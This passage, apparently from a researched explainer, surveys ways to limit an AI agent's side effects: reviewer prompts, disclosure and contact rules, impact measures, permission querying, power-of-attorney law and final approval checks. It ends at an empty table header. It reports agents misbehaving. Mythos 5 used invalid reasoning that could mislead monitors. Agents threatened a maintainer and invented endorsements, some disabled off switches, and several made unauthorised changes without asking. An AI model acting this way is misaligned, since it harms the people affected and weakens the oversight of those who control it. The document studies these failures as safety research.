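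This can go wrong even when the agent isn't scheming. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the maintainer was only a simulated part of the exercise. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, for example, although many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They add that similar reasoning in a separate incident at Anthropic would probably have misled the software that monitors the model. It could easily mislead a tired consultant reading a one-line explanation, too.

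One protection is to have ordinary software write the prompt from the call. The prompt would show the recipient, the full text, the price and the refund terms first, with the agent's reason labeled underneath. AP2's trusted surface does something similar for payments. This approach works well for a flight or an email but less well for a long command, which most people could not judge without an explanation.

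The consultant should also limit how often the agent can repeat a request. Yan's reviewers stopped 59.6% of unrequested actions. If the agent could reword each refused request and try once more, and the second answer were independent of the first, they would stop only 0.596², or about 36%. With the other values from the earlier example, the loss above which a never rule is better than asking would fall from about $433 to under $300. People who have refused once are probably more likely to refuse again, so the real drop should be smaller. Even so, a refusal should cover any request for the same effect, however it is worded, and should last until the consultant changes it.

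If conversation persuades more than a fixed message, as the experiments on political opinions suggest, it may also be unwise to let the agent argue for its own request in a chat. The consultant could instead question a separate model that sees the proposed action but has no task to complete.

### Possible rules and their weaknesses

The simplest rule requires an agent to disclose that it is an AI. A website can request this in the permission file that Marro and colleagues propose. One of their examples requires an agent to add "_bot" to its username when it creates an account. RealityTest, a benchmark AISI released in June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. Disclosure lets readers decide how much weight to give a message, but it does not make the message harmless. Shambaugh knew that his attacker was an AI agent, and the post still threatened his reputation.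 He also could not tell from the label who was responsible for the agent, so he wants platforms to be able to trace agents to their operators.

A ban on false identities is easier to enforce, because software can restrict an agent to accounts its principal has set up and block it from opening others. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for not completing an attack, and in one example it could not get an email address or a new account. Blocking new accounts would therefore have some effect even on an agent that ignores its instructions. The agent could still lie about itself in a message from a genuine account, for example by claiming that the consultant's lawyer had approved a contract.

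Software can also limit unsolicited and repeated contact. One example rule from Marro and colleagues forbids agents to message a site's users directly but lets them write to its administrators, and another limits posting to ten times an hour. For the consultant's agent, a reasonable rule would be one message and one reminder to each person until that person replies. The software has to count messages across email, chat and web forms together, or the agent could send the same person two through each. This rule limits nagging but doesn't prevent threats, since a threat can be made in a single message.

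Reviewing the content of messages can catch a threat, but it takes the reviewer's time. It works worst when the harm depends on facts outside the message. In the AISI incident, a reviewer who read each invented endorsement separately might have seen only ordinary support for a piece of code. The deception was obvious only to someone who knew that one agent controlled all the accounts, so a reviewer needs to see the whole conversation and every identity the agent has used.

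Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead to a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken", in a manner that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone "significant harm".

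A company could break this rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. But all the conditions must hold, which excludes most of what would worry the consultant. A false claim about a rival hotel's price is deceptive and may change the hotel's decision, but losing €40 a night is unlikely to count as significant harm. A charity's invented deadline would probably not be banned if it led each reader to give €20, but it might be if it led one reader to give away their savings. The agent's software would have to predict how much harm each reader would suffer before sending the letter, even though the text is the same in both cases.

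## Measuring side effects that nobody listed

Each rule so far applies to something named in advance, such as a payee, a website or a kind of message, and does not cover harm that nobody thought to name. Researchers who trained much simpler agents had the same problem, and from 2016 some of them tried to solve it without a list. They penalised an agent for any change to its surroundings beyond what its task required. Such a change is a *side effect*, and a formula that scores how much an agent changes its surroundings, without listing the changes in advance, is an *impact measure*.

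Most of this research used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, earns points called *reward*, and learns to earn more. The agents moved around small simulated worlds and could not use language.

### The vase and the frame problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because going around takes longer. They can penalize it for knocking over the vase, but it may still short out a socket or damage a wall. A designer who rewards one thing implicitly treats everything else as worthless, so the robot may do a lot of damage for a tiny advantage.

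Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising an agent for changing its environment. They expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Side effects also vary less than tasks do. A cleaning robot and a painting robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture.

In a footnote, they connected this to the *frame problem*, which researchers in logic-based AI identified in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as the difficulty of stating an action's effects in logic without also stating everything the action leaves unchanged. Suppose a program contains only the facts that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and carries it into the garden. The program can deduce that the object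 is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither fact rules out a change of colour during the move. A programmer has to add a separate statement for each pair of an action and a property it does not affect. With *M* actions and *N* properties, that makes almost *M* × *N* statements, or nearly 100,000 for 50 actions and 2,000 properties.

Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Impact measures turn this assumption into a preference that the agent should leave things unchanged unless its task gives it a reason to change them. The designer therefore has to describe only the task.

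The default works only with a sensible description of the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point with the "fridgeon", his name for any particle in the universe at a time when his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off turns an astronomical number of fridgeons into non-fridgeons. This is a silly way to count changes, but software can't rule it out unless someone chooses a better one. Amodei and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a spinning fan, which is either constant or constantly changing depending on how the software represents it.

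### What to compare with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that every impact measure involves two choices: what to compare the present with, and how to measure the difference. At each step the agent receives

*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the surroundings, *s*′ is the *baseline*, meaning the state to compare it with, *d* is the *deviation measure*, and *β* is a weight. The penalty discourages change without forbidding it. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Breaking the vase saves only a few steps, so it is not worth the penalty.

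Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- *Starting state*: the surroundings as they were when the agent began.
- *Inaction*: the surroundings as they would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the surroundings as they would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Suppose a colleague adds a meeting to the consultant's calendar after the Lisbon agent starts work. The agent then adds a flight and later a hotel. When the agent adds the hotel, the starting-state baseline counts all three entries as changes. The inaction baseline counts the flight and the hotel. The stepwise baseline counts only the hotel, because it counted the flight when the agent added it.

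The stepwise baseline alone misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later and breaks only when it reaches the end. To catch such effects, the software also simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without, and compares them.

### Two ways to measure lost options

The deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed is *relative reachability*. Let *R*(*a*; *x*) be 1 if the agent can get from state *a* to state *x*, and 0 if it cannot. (A designer can also use values in between, so that states that take longer to reach count for less.) If *S* is the set of all states, the penalty is

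*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) · Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

The formula measures how much harder each state is to reach from the present state than from the baseline. It then averages these values, counting any state that has become easier to reach as zero.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents a related method, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, which it does not pursue. They are there to show whether an action changes what the agent could achieve if someone gave it a different task. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could score on extra goal *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In a later version of the formula, an agent with *N* extra goals receives

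*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*N*) · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

that is, the reward for its task minus a weight *λ* times the average change in what it could achieve on the extra goals. What people really want is a goal that the designers failed to write down. Turner's idea is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue that one too.

A small example shows how both measures work. A box stands on the middle square of a three-by-three room, and the agent has to clear that square. It can push the box but not pull it. For simplicity, a state is just the position of the box, and time does not matter. From the middle, the agent can get the box to any of the nine squares. If it pushes the box against the bottom wall, it can no longer get behind the box to push it back. It can only slide the box along the wall, so the box can reach only three squares.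 A box in a corner is stuck there.

Relative reachability gives a penalty of 6/9 for pushing the box against the wall, because six of the nine positions are then out of reach, and 8/9 for pushing it into the corner. For attainable utility preservation, suppose the extra goals are to have the box in the middle (worth 6 points), against the top wall (3 points) and in the bottom-left corner (3 points). Pushing the box against the bottom wall rules out the middle and the top wall, so the average change is (6 + 3 + 0)/3 = 3. Pushing it into the bottom-right corner rules out all three, so the average is (6 + 3 + 3)/3 = 4.

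| Final position of the box | Squares it can still occupy | Can it return to the middle? | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (left alone) | 9 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom wall | 3 | No | 0.67 | 3 |
| Bottom-right corner | 1 | No | 0.89 | 4 |

Both measures penalize the corner more than the wall, although nobody told the agent that corners are bad. The agent's choice also depends on the weight. Suppose the task earns 10 points if the box ends up in the corner, where it takes up less useful space, and 9 if it ends up against the wall. With attainable utility preservation, the agent receives 10 − 4*λ* for the corner, 9 − 3*λ* for the wall and 0 for leaving the box alone. It chooses the corner if *λ* is below 1, chooses the wall if *λ* is between 1 and 3, and leaves the box alone if *λ* is above 3. With relative reachability,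 it chooses the wall if *β* is between 4.5 and 13.5.

Relative reachability ignores gains, but attainable utility preservation penalises them as much as losses. Turner includes gains because an agent can achieve almost nothing once someone switches it off, so disabling the off switch increases what it could achieve on nearly every goal. A formula that counted only losses would not discourage this.

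### Three bad incentives

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in tiny grid worlds and found that a poor combination could make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state. Agents using the starting-state baseline with either of the two measures took the sushi off the belt, although this did not help them reach their own goal. The Lisbon agent could have a similar incentive to delete the colleague's meeting, since that would restore the calendar to its original state.

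The inaction baseline removes this incentive to interfere but can lead an agent to undo the benefits of its task. In another world, the agent earns points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent might book a flight, report success and then cancel the booking. The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalising each action only once.

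The remaining bad incentive comes from the deviation measure. Before relative reachability, researchers often checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline. Under that test, any irreversible change gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases gets no larger a penalty than breaking one. In the nine-square room, pushing the box to the wall also gets the same penalty as pushing it into the corner, since the box cannot return to the middle from either. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this measure pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline they used.

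Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, each with the stepwise baseline, avoided all three problems. Krakovna and colleagues call this a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent. They gave their program a perfect model for predicting what would happen if it did nothing, and tuned the weight separately for each test. Their exact formula also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a small grid.

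Turner's grid tests included one with an off switch. An agent that planned ahead with a perfect model left the switch alone and passed the other four tests. One that learned without such a model disabled the switch, because the benefit of doing so came too late for the formula to penalise it enough. The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough, which suggests that many different goals depend on the same options.

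### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, where each square of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its eight neighbours, so one small disturbance can spread across the board. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. The board also contains fragile green patterns that earn it nothing. At the end, the software compares the green patterns with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

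Agents trained only to earn points often wrecked the green patterns, and further training made them more efficient but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every square that differed from the starting state. It helped somewhat on boards where nothing else changed. But on boards with *spawners*, squares that keep producing new life, the penalised agent tended to destroy the spawners, much like the agent that removed the sushi. With larger penalties, agents tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks.

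*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single extra goal that no person chose. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to summarise each view of the board in one number, and the extra goal was to make that number high. The agent spent a million steps learning how high it could get the number from different situations. It then trained on the real task, with a penalty for actions that changed how high it could get the number.

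| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent with no penalty | Reward, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a fairly empty board | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among many green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns on a board with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, even one meaningless number helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces what an agent can achieve on most goals, so tracking its ability to achieve almost any single goal would reveal the damage. The simple penalty for changed squares caused fewer side effects than this method when the agent removed red patterns or built among many green ones, but on boards with spawners it usually left the agent with no reward. Raising the weight far enough made the agent stop moving. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues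 tested each agent on the same eight boards it had trained on. When they used more boards, side effects tended to increase but stayed below those of the agent with no penalty.

### Why a small change can be worse than a large one

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argued that these successes left basic problems unsolved. Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for an agent driving a car. It can also be false for office work. If the Lisbon agent has cancelled one hotel room and not yet booked another, doing nothing leaves the consultant without a room.

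An agent should also undo some of its changes. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the robot has no reason to close it. The Lisbon agent should likewise delete a temporary copy of the passport scan, but not cancel the flight. Lindner and colleagues found that existing baselines either allowed both kinds of undoing or prevented both.

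Their most serious objection is that the size of a change does not show how bad it is. In their example, an agent that runs a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless waste, and changing the weight of the penalty would not correct this. For the consultant, emailing the client's prices to a rival changes far less than rescheduling a meeting, which sends notices to forty people. Attainable utility preservation can distinguish the two if someone chooses extra goals that reflect what matters, but then that person again has to think of everything.

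Choosing the weight is also difficult, because the useful range can be small and a designer who lowers the weight in steps can jump over it. In the nine-square room, an agent with *λ* = 4 does nothing, and one with *λ* = 0.5 pushes the box into the corner. The problem is worse in a world where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, because every action then looks like a big change.

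Lindner and colleagues also suggested that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask a person, rather than count against the action. The impact measure would then determine when an "ask" rule applies. It could be fairly crude, since a mistake would often result only in an unnecessary question.

### Language-model agents

Few researchers have applied these measures to agents based on language models. The closest attempt, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the extra goals with scores from other models. At each step, the main model rates the available actions. Several smaller models then score each action on a concern such as harm or honesty. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious fallback action.

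Their method also adjusts the weight automatically. After each step it changes *λ* to

*λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*),

where *ℓ* is the harm that occurred, *α* is the harm rate that the designer will accept, and *η* controls the size of the adjustment. With *η* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.1, a step with one violation raises *λ* by 0.09 and a step without any lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one step in ten contains a violation, which is the accepted rate. In a text adventure with ethical choices, a model with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average game score fell from 54 to 49.

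This solves much of the problem of choosing a weight, but it gives up the original aim of covering effects that nobody listed. The smaller models score particular concerns, so an unexpected harm that affects none of their scores carries no penalty. Someone also has to report the harm after each step. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to rare catastrophes. The consultant might accept a clumsy email one time in ten, but not the theft of a passport number at that rate.

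Other recent systems predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate computers and *SeerGuard* (2026) for agents that operate phones. These predictions could replace the perfect simulator in the grid worlds, but someone still has to decide which predicted consequences are bad. *SafePred* reports that its method is limited by the quality of the model's reasoning and of the written safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions more influence did not consistently improve safety. The predictions became less reliable further into the future, and agents did not always act on the correct ones.

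*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a related quantity, *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions influence future states. The paper uses it to assess how capable agents are, not to limit them. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment in 2016 but noted that it measures control more than damage. For example, a button that cuts the power to a million houses offers only two choices, so it adds just one bit of empowerment.

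Researchers who measure side effects in office work have mostly gone back to lists. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test with 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user authorised, and nearly any other change counts as a side effect. This is the same default as in the frame problem, and it works here because the test's designers know every record in their simulated office. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was about twice as high when records were linked, for example in a series of recurring meetings, as when they were independent. When a request was ambiguous, the models made a change without asking 38.8% of the time, despite an instruction to ask.

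### Asking about the changes that matter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an older approach, which is the closest to a permission list. The agent divides the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change *free* features, must never change *locked* ones, and treats *unknown* ones as locked until the user says otherwise. These groups correspond closely to allow, never and ask rules.

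To decide which unknown features to ask about, the agent first makes the best plan it could follow if all of them were free to change, and lists the ones that plan would change. It then treats various combinations of the listed features as locked, plans again, and adds any new features that the new plans would change. When no new ones appear, the list contains every feature worth asking about.

Suppose the Lisbon agent does not know whether it may move a team call, a dentist's appointment or a reading group. It finds three plans:

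| Plan | What it moves | Price of the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Morning flight | The team call | €300 |
| Afternoon flight | The dentist's appointment | €340 |
| Evening flight | Nothing | €400 |

No plan moves the reading group, so the agent never mentions it. If it can ask about only one of the other two, it compares how much it might regret each question. Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best plan available after question *q* if the user would in fact allow the changes *c*. The agent chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, where

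maximum regret of *q* = max over *q*′ and *c* of [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)].

If the agent asks about the call, the worst case is that the call can't be moved but the appointment can. It then pays €400 for a flight, when asking about the appointment would have led to one for €340, a regret of €60. If it asks about the appointment, the worst case is that only the call can be moved, which gives a regret of €100. It should therefore ask about the call.

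Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated rooms where a robot did not know which of ten carpets it could walk on. Their method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over simpler ways of choosing questions was largest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only some of them. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), they had the agent ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none existed.

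This way, the user gets fewer questions, and they come before the agent has done anything and in the context of a whole plan. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that people also review plans more carefully than single actions. But the agent has to know every feature and how each action affects it. If its software doesn't track whether a carpet is clean, it will walk across the carpet without asking. Language models may also need training to ask at all. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of the small models trained in the study learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

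### Using lost options to find missing rules

Nobody could calculate relative reachability for the consultant's mailbox. The box in the nine-square room has nine possible positions, but a mailbox with 1,000 emails, each of which the agent can keep or delete, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 302 digits. The client's reaction to an email is even harder to account for, because no record of states includes what the client thinks after reading it. It is also hard to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing, because the client, the airline and the consultant's colleagues all keep acting.

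The consultant can still borrow the idea behind the measures. Turner's agents needed only a few arbitrary goals to detect many kinds of damage. The consultant could write down five ordinary things they might want to do next month, and check whether each action the agent could take would make any of them impossible or much harder. The five might be postponing the trip, checking what the client agreed to in January, paying an unexpected bill, switching to another assistant, and stopping the agent.

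| Action | What it would prevent or make harder |
|---|---|
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Postponing the trip |
| Archive 300 old emails | Nothing |
| Delete 300 old emails | Checking what the client agreed to |
| Replace the account's recovery address with one the agent controls | Switching to another assistant; stopping the agent |
| Email the passport number to a stranger | Nothing |

The consultant should compare taking the action with skipping it, as in the stepwise baseline. Otherwise, the consultant may blame the agent for changes that other people made. If skipping the action would leave a job half done, as with the cancelled hotel room, it is better to compare with stopping at the nearest safe point.

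The exercise is useful for finding effects that need a rule, but not for ranking them. The ticket and the deleted emails each block one item, yet the consultant might lose €300 in one case and a lawsuit in the other. The exercise also misses effects that block nothing. Sending the passport number leaves the consultant's options intact but gives a stranger new ones. The post attacking Scott Shambaugh would also have been missed, since it took no options away from the agent's operator. The consultant can catch some of these cases by adding items for other people, such as the client's ability to keep its prices secret.

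## Rules for effects that are on no list

The Lisbon agent will eventually do something that no specific rule covers, however carefully the consultant looks for gaps. Suppose the client asks when the consultant is free in March. The consultant shares a calendar with five colleagues, and outsiders cannot see it, so the agent starts to change its visibility from "team" to "anyone with the link". The client could then pick a time without further emails, but anyone who got the link could also read the names of the consultant's other clients. The consultant has rules for adding, moving and deleting events but none for changing visibility, so the default rule applies.

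### Closed and open lists

A *closed list* names what the agent may do, and the software blocks or questions everything else. An *open list* names what the agent may not do, and the software permits everything else. With a closed list, the agent stops before publishing the calendar, and the consultant either sees a prompt or finds the client still waiting for an answer. With an open list, the agent publishes the calendar and arranges the meeting, and the consultant may not notice for months.

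Saltzer and Schroeder preferred closed lists because people soon notice what they omit. The case for an open list is that most unforeseen actions are harmless, and many are useful. The agent might set the calendar to show Lisbon time or give the travel days their own colour. A closed list would hold both for approval, and a consultant who has to approve colours may stop reading the prompts.

Experience can make an open list look safer than it is. Suppose one unlisted action in 100 is unwanted, and one unwanted action in 100 costs $20,000 while the rest cost nothing. The average unwanted action then costs $200. With the other values from the earlier decision rule, asking is better than allowing when that average is above about $132, so the consultant should ask. But after 5,000 unlisted actions, there is still a 60% chance that no $20,000 loss has occurred, and the consultant could easily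 conclude that the open list works.

A closed list can also have gaps. If it allows a tool called "update calendar", and that tool sets visibility as well as meeting times, the software never applies the default rule to a change in visibility. The protection depends on how narrow the entries are.

### The law of powers of attorney

Lawyers have long written permissions for human general-purpose agents. In a power of attorney, one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act on their behalf. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model law that several US states have enacted in some version, combines the two kinds of list.

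The principal can grant authority over everything the principal could do, and the agent then has broad powers without a list of permitted acts. But Section 201 names certain acts that the agent may do only if the document "expressly grants the agent the authority", as Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* puts it. The official comment on the Act explains that these acts put the principal's property and plans for inheritance at risk, so nobody should infer them from a general grant. Most have a counterpart for software agents:

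| Act that needs an express grant | Counterpart for a software agent |
|---|---|
| Create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime | Set up a lasting arrangement that lets others manage the principal's money or files |
| Make a gift | Donate money, or give away loyalty points |
| Create or change rights of survivorship, which pass property to a surviving co-owner | Add a co-owner to an account or shared folder |
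| Create or change a beneficiary designation | Change who receives a refund, or the recovery address of an account |
| Delegate the authority | Start a sub-agent, or give an access token to another service |
| Waive the right to a survivor's pension from an annuity | No close counterpart; perhaps giving up a right to cancel |
| Use powers that the principal holds on behalf of others | Use the consultant's administrator access to a client's system |
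| Disclaim property (an optional entry) | Decline compensation for a delayed flight |

These acts give away property, redirect it or pass on power. An agent seldom needs them for everyday business, so requiring express permission would rarely interrupt its work. The consultant could adopt the same rule, so that "arrange the trip" never implies permission to make a gift or change a recovery address.

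Section 201 would not stop the agent from publishing the calendar, because its list protects property rather than confidential information. States have had to extend such lists as people moved their affairs online. Delaware's version, which FindLaw reproduces, adds powers over digital accounts. In California, an agent gets the content of the principal's electronic messages only to the extent that the document expressly grants it (Counsel Stack, *California § 879.1*). The Governor of California (2026) signed a bill on 30 June updating the state's standard form. The new form takes effect in January 2027 and has one entry for digital assets without message content and another that adds the content (BHBA, *September 2026 Legal Updates*, 2026). The consultant's agent might need a similar distinction between seeing who has written and reading what they wrote.

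The Act relies on duties for everything that Section 201 does not name. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. The agent must also act in good faith and within the authority granted. The principal cannot waive these duties. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 398* (2026) restates them in an amended version of the state's law. A human assistant with these duties would probably realise that the consultant keeps client names confidential, and send the client three free dates instead of a link.

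Some of the Act's other rules would be dangerous in software. When two grants of authority overlap, the broader one controls, whereas in Codex a deny rule overrides an allow rule. A grant also covers property that the principal acquires later. If the consultant lets an agent send files from the trip folder to a hotel, a similar rule would also let it send the hotel a confidential contract that someone saves there next month.

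The law can be generous because a human agent has something to lose. The principal can go to court, and the agent must record all spending unless the document provides otherwise. A software agent has no money of its own, and a court can act only after the client names are public.

### Who fills the gaps

Economists call an agreement an *incomplete contract* if it does not specify what each party should do in every possible situation. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every case and writing down even the foreseeable ones would take too much work. A workable contract therefore has to specify who decides the cases it leaves out. An agent's default rule does this for effects that are on no list. "Never" leaves the decision with whoever wrote the list, "ask" gives it to the reviewer, and "allow" gives it to the agent.

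Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this idea to AI. They argued that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A worker paid to carry a box across a room would walk around a vase, even if the contract does not mention vases. They proposed research on AI that fills gaps in its instructions as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right behaviour for every possible input and output, far too many to list.

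The main objection is that an agent may know an implied term and still not follow it. In AISI's replays, when asked, Mythos 5 usually recognised that its attack would harm a real person, but it mostly stopped only after AISI added an explicit instruction. Writing down the most important implied terms is therefore worthwhile, even if a person would find them too obvious to mention.

Implied terms also differ between workplaces. In some offices everyone's calendar is open, and an agent that learned from those offices might consider it normal to publish this calendar.

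### Permissions derived from each task

A closed list causes fewer needless interruptions if software writes a new one for every task, as PAuth does for exact calls. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to rules about order and conditions, which a fixed list of tools cannot express. The researchers examined instruction files that programmers had written for coding agents and found that 90% of the projects had rules about order, such as running tests before committing code. More than 40% had conditions, such as allowing internet access only for one official service.

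FAVA works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the task into a structured record of its purpose, the data involved, the actions, any preconditions and the places data may go. Each entry refers to the words that support it.
2. Ordinary software turns the record into a graph that shows which data flows into which action. Labels such as "secret" travel along the connections.
3. Before each action with an effect, the software adds what the agent has done so far. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then checks the graph against the policy.
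4. FAVA blocks the action if it would break a rule. Otherwise it allows the action if the record marks the task as harmless, and blocks it if the risk is unclear.

One such rule is that secret data must not leave over the network. Let *H*(*v*, secret) mean that action *v* carries secret data, and *A*(*v*, send) that it has permission to send. The rule is then

¬(*H*(*v*, secret) ∧ *A*(*v*, send)) for every action *v*.

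FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. It blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. Results differed widely between the tests. In the 576 cases from two collections of tasks in ordinary language, FAVA allowed 3 of the 72 harmless actions. It was right in 500 of the 576 cases, while a rule that blocked everything would have been right in 504. FAVA was right in all of the other 225 cases, but 190 of them included labelled evidence of what the agent had done, which a real task would not supply.

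Most of the errors occurred when the language model read the task. In one case, FAVA blocked an apology because it quoted offensive words the user had supplied. In another, the model missed a project's testing requirements, so the solver had no rule to enforce. The calendar could cause either kind of error. If the record marked "arrange the trip" as harmless and did not label the client names confidential, FAVA would probably let the agent publish them. If the record marked the risk as unclear, FAVA might also block the flight.

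### Caps, copies, delays and backups

Some protections work without anyone naming the effect or interpreting the task.

A *cap* limits how many changes of any kind the agent can make in a given time. If the cap is 20 changes an hour and the consultant checks every three hours, the agent can make at most 60 changes between checks. A cap would have contained the Claude session that tried to stop processes in about two thousand places. The software has to count changes rather than commands, because one command can delete a whole folder of files. Even a strict cap would not protect the calendar, because a single change can publish it.

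The agent can also work on a copy of the calendar or the trip folder. The software compares the copy with the original, and the consultant approves the differences before they take effect. The comparison can reveal a change that nobody had thought of, provided the copy includes the sharing settings. But an agent that can read the copy and connect to the internet can still leak what it reads. A copy also goes out of date as colleagues add meetings, and the airline will not provide a copy of its booking system.

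A *delay* holds each action for a while so that someone can cancel it, but it helps only if someone checks the queue in time. If the consultant checks every four hours, a ten-minute delay gives them about a 4% chance of seeing any given action before it runs. A four-hour delay would give them a chance to see every action, but the cheap fare might be gone by then.

A *backup* lets the consultant restore lost files, as long as the agent cannot alter the backup. It should therefore be stored under an account the agent cannot use, and the agent should not be able to shorten the provider's retention period. Restoring last night's backup also discards any work the consultant's colleagues have done since.

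### A final check before an action becomes permanent

The consultant may withdraw approval for an action that is waiting in a queue. Powers of attorney raise the same problem. Under the Act, a bank that does not know a power has ended can continue to rely on it in good faith. Software can likewise act on an approval that is no longer valid, or that never covered the action.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the software did something the approval did not cover. For example, Cursor, a coding tool, could show the user a command without some of its details. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For instance, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could run a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw,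 so the sample does not show how common such flaws are in general.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service that makes an action permanent should check it in the same indivisible step. At least one justification has to meet all of these conditions:

- the approval is still valid and covers this exact effect;
- the facts it relied on are still true;
- any steps that had to come first are complete;
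- the request matches what the approver approved;
- nobody has cancelled this part of the task.

A single justification has to meet all the conditions. Suppose the consultant approves sending the client version 7 of an itinerary. A colleague then edits it, and the consultant approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval. Software that checks each condition separately could find that the approval for version 7 is still valid and that the withdrawn approval is for the current version, then send version 8 without a valid approval for it.

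Santos-Grueiro tested how agents behave without this check. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool it could use to check the status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change:

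| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
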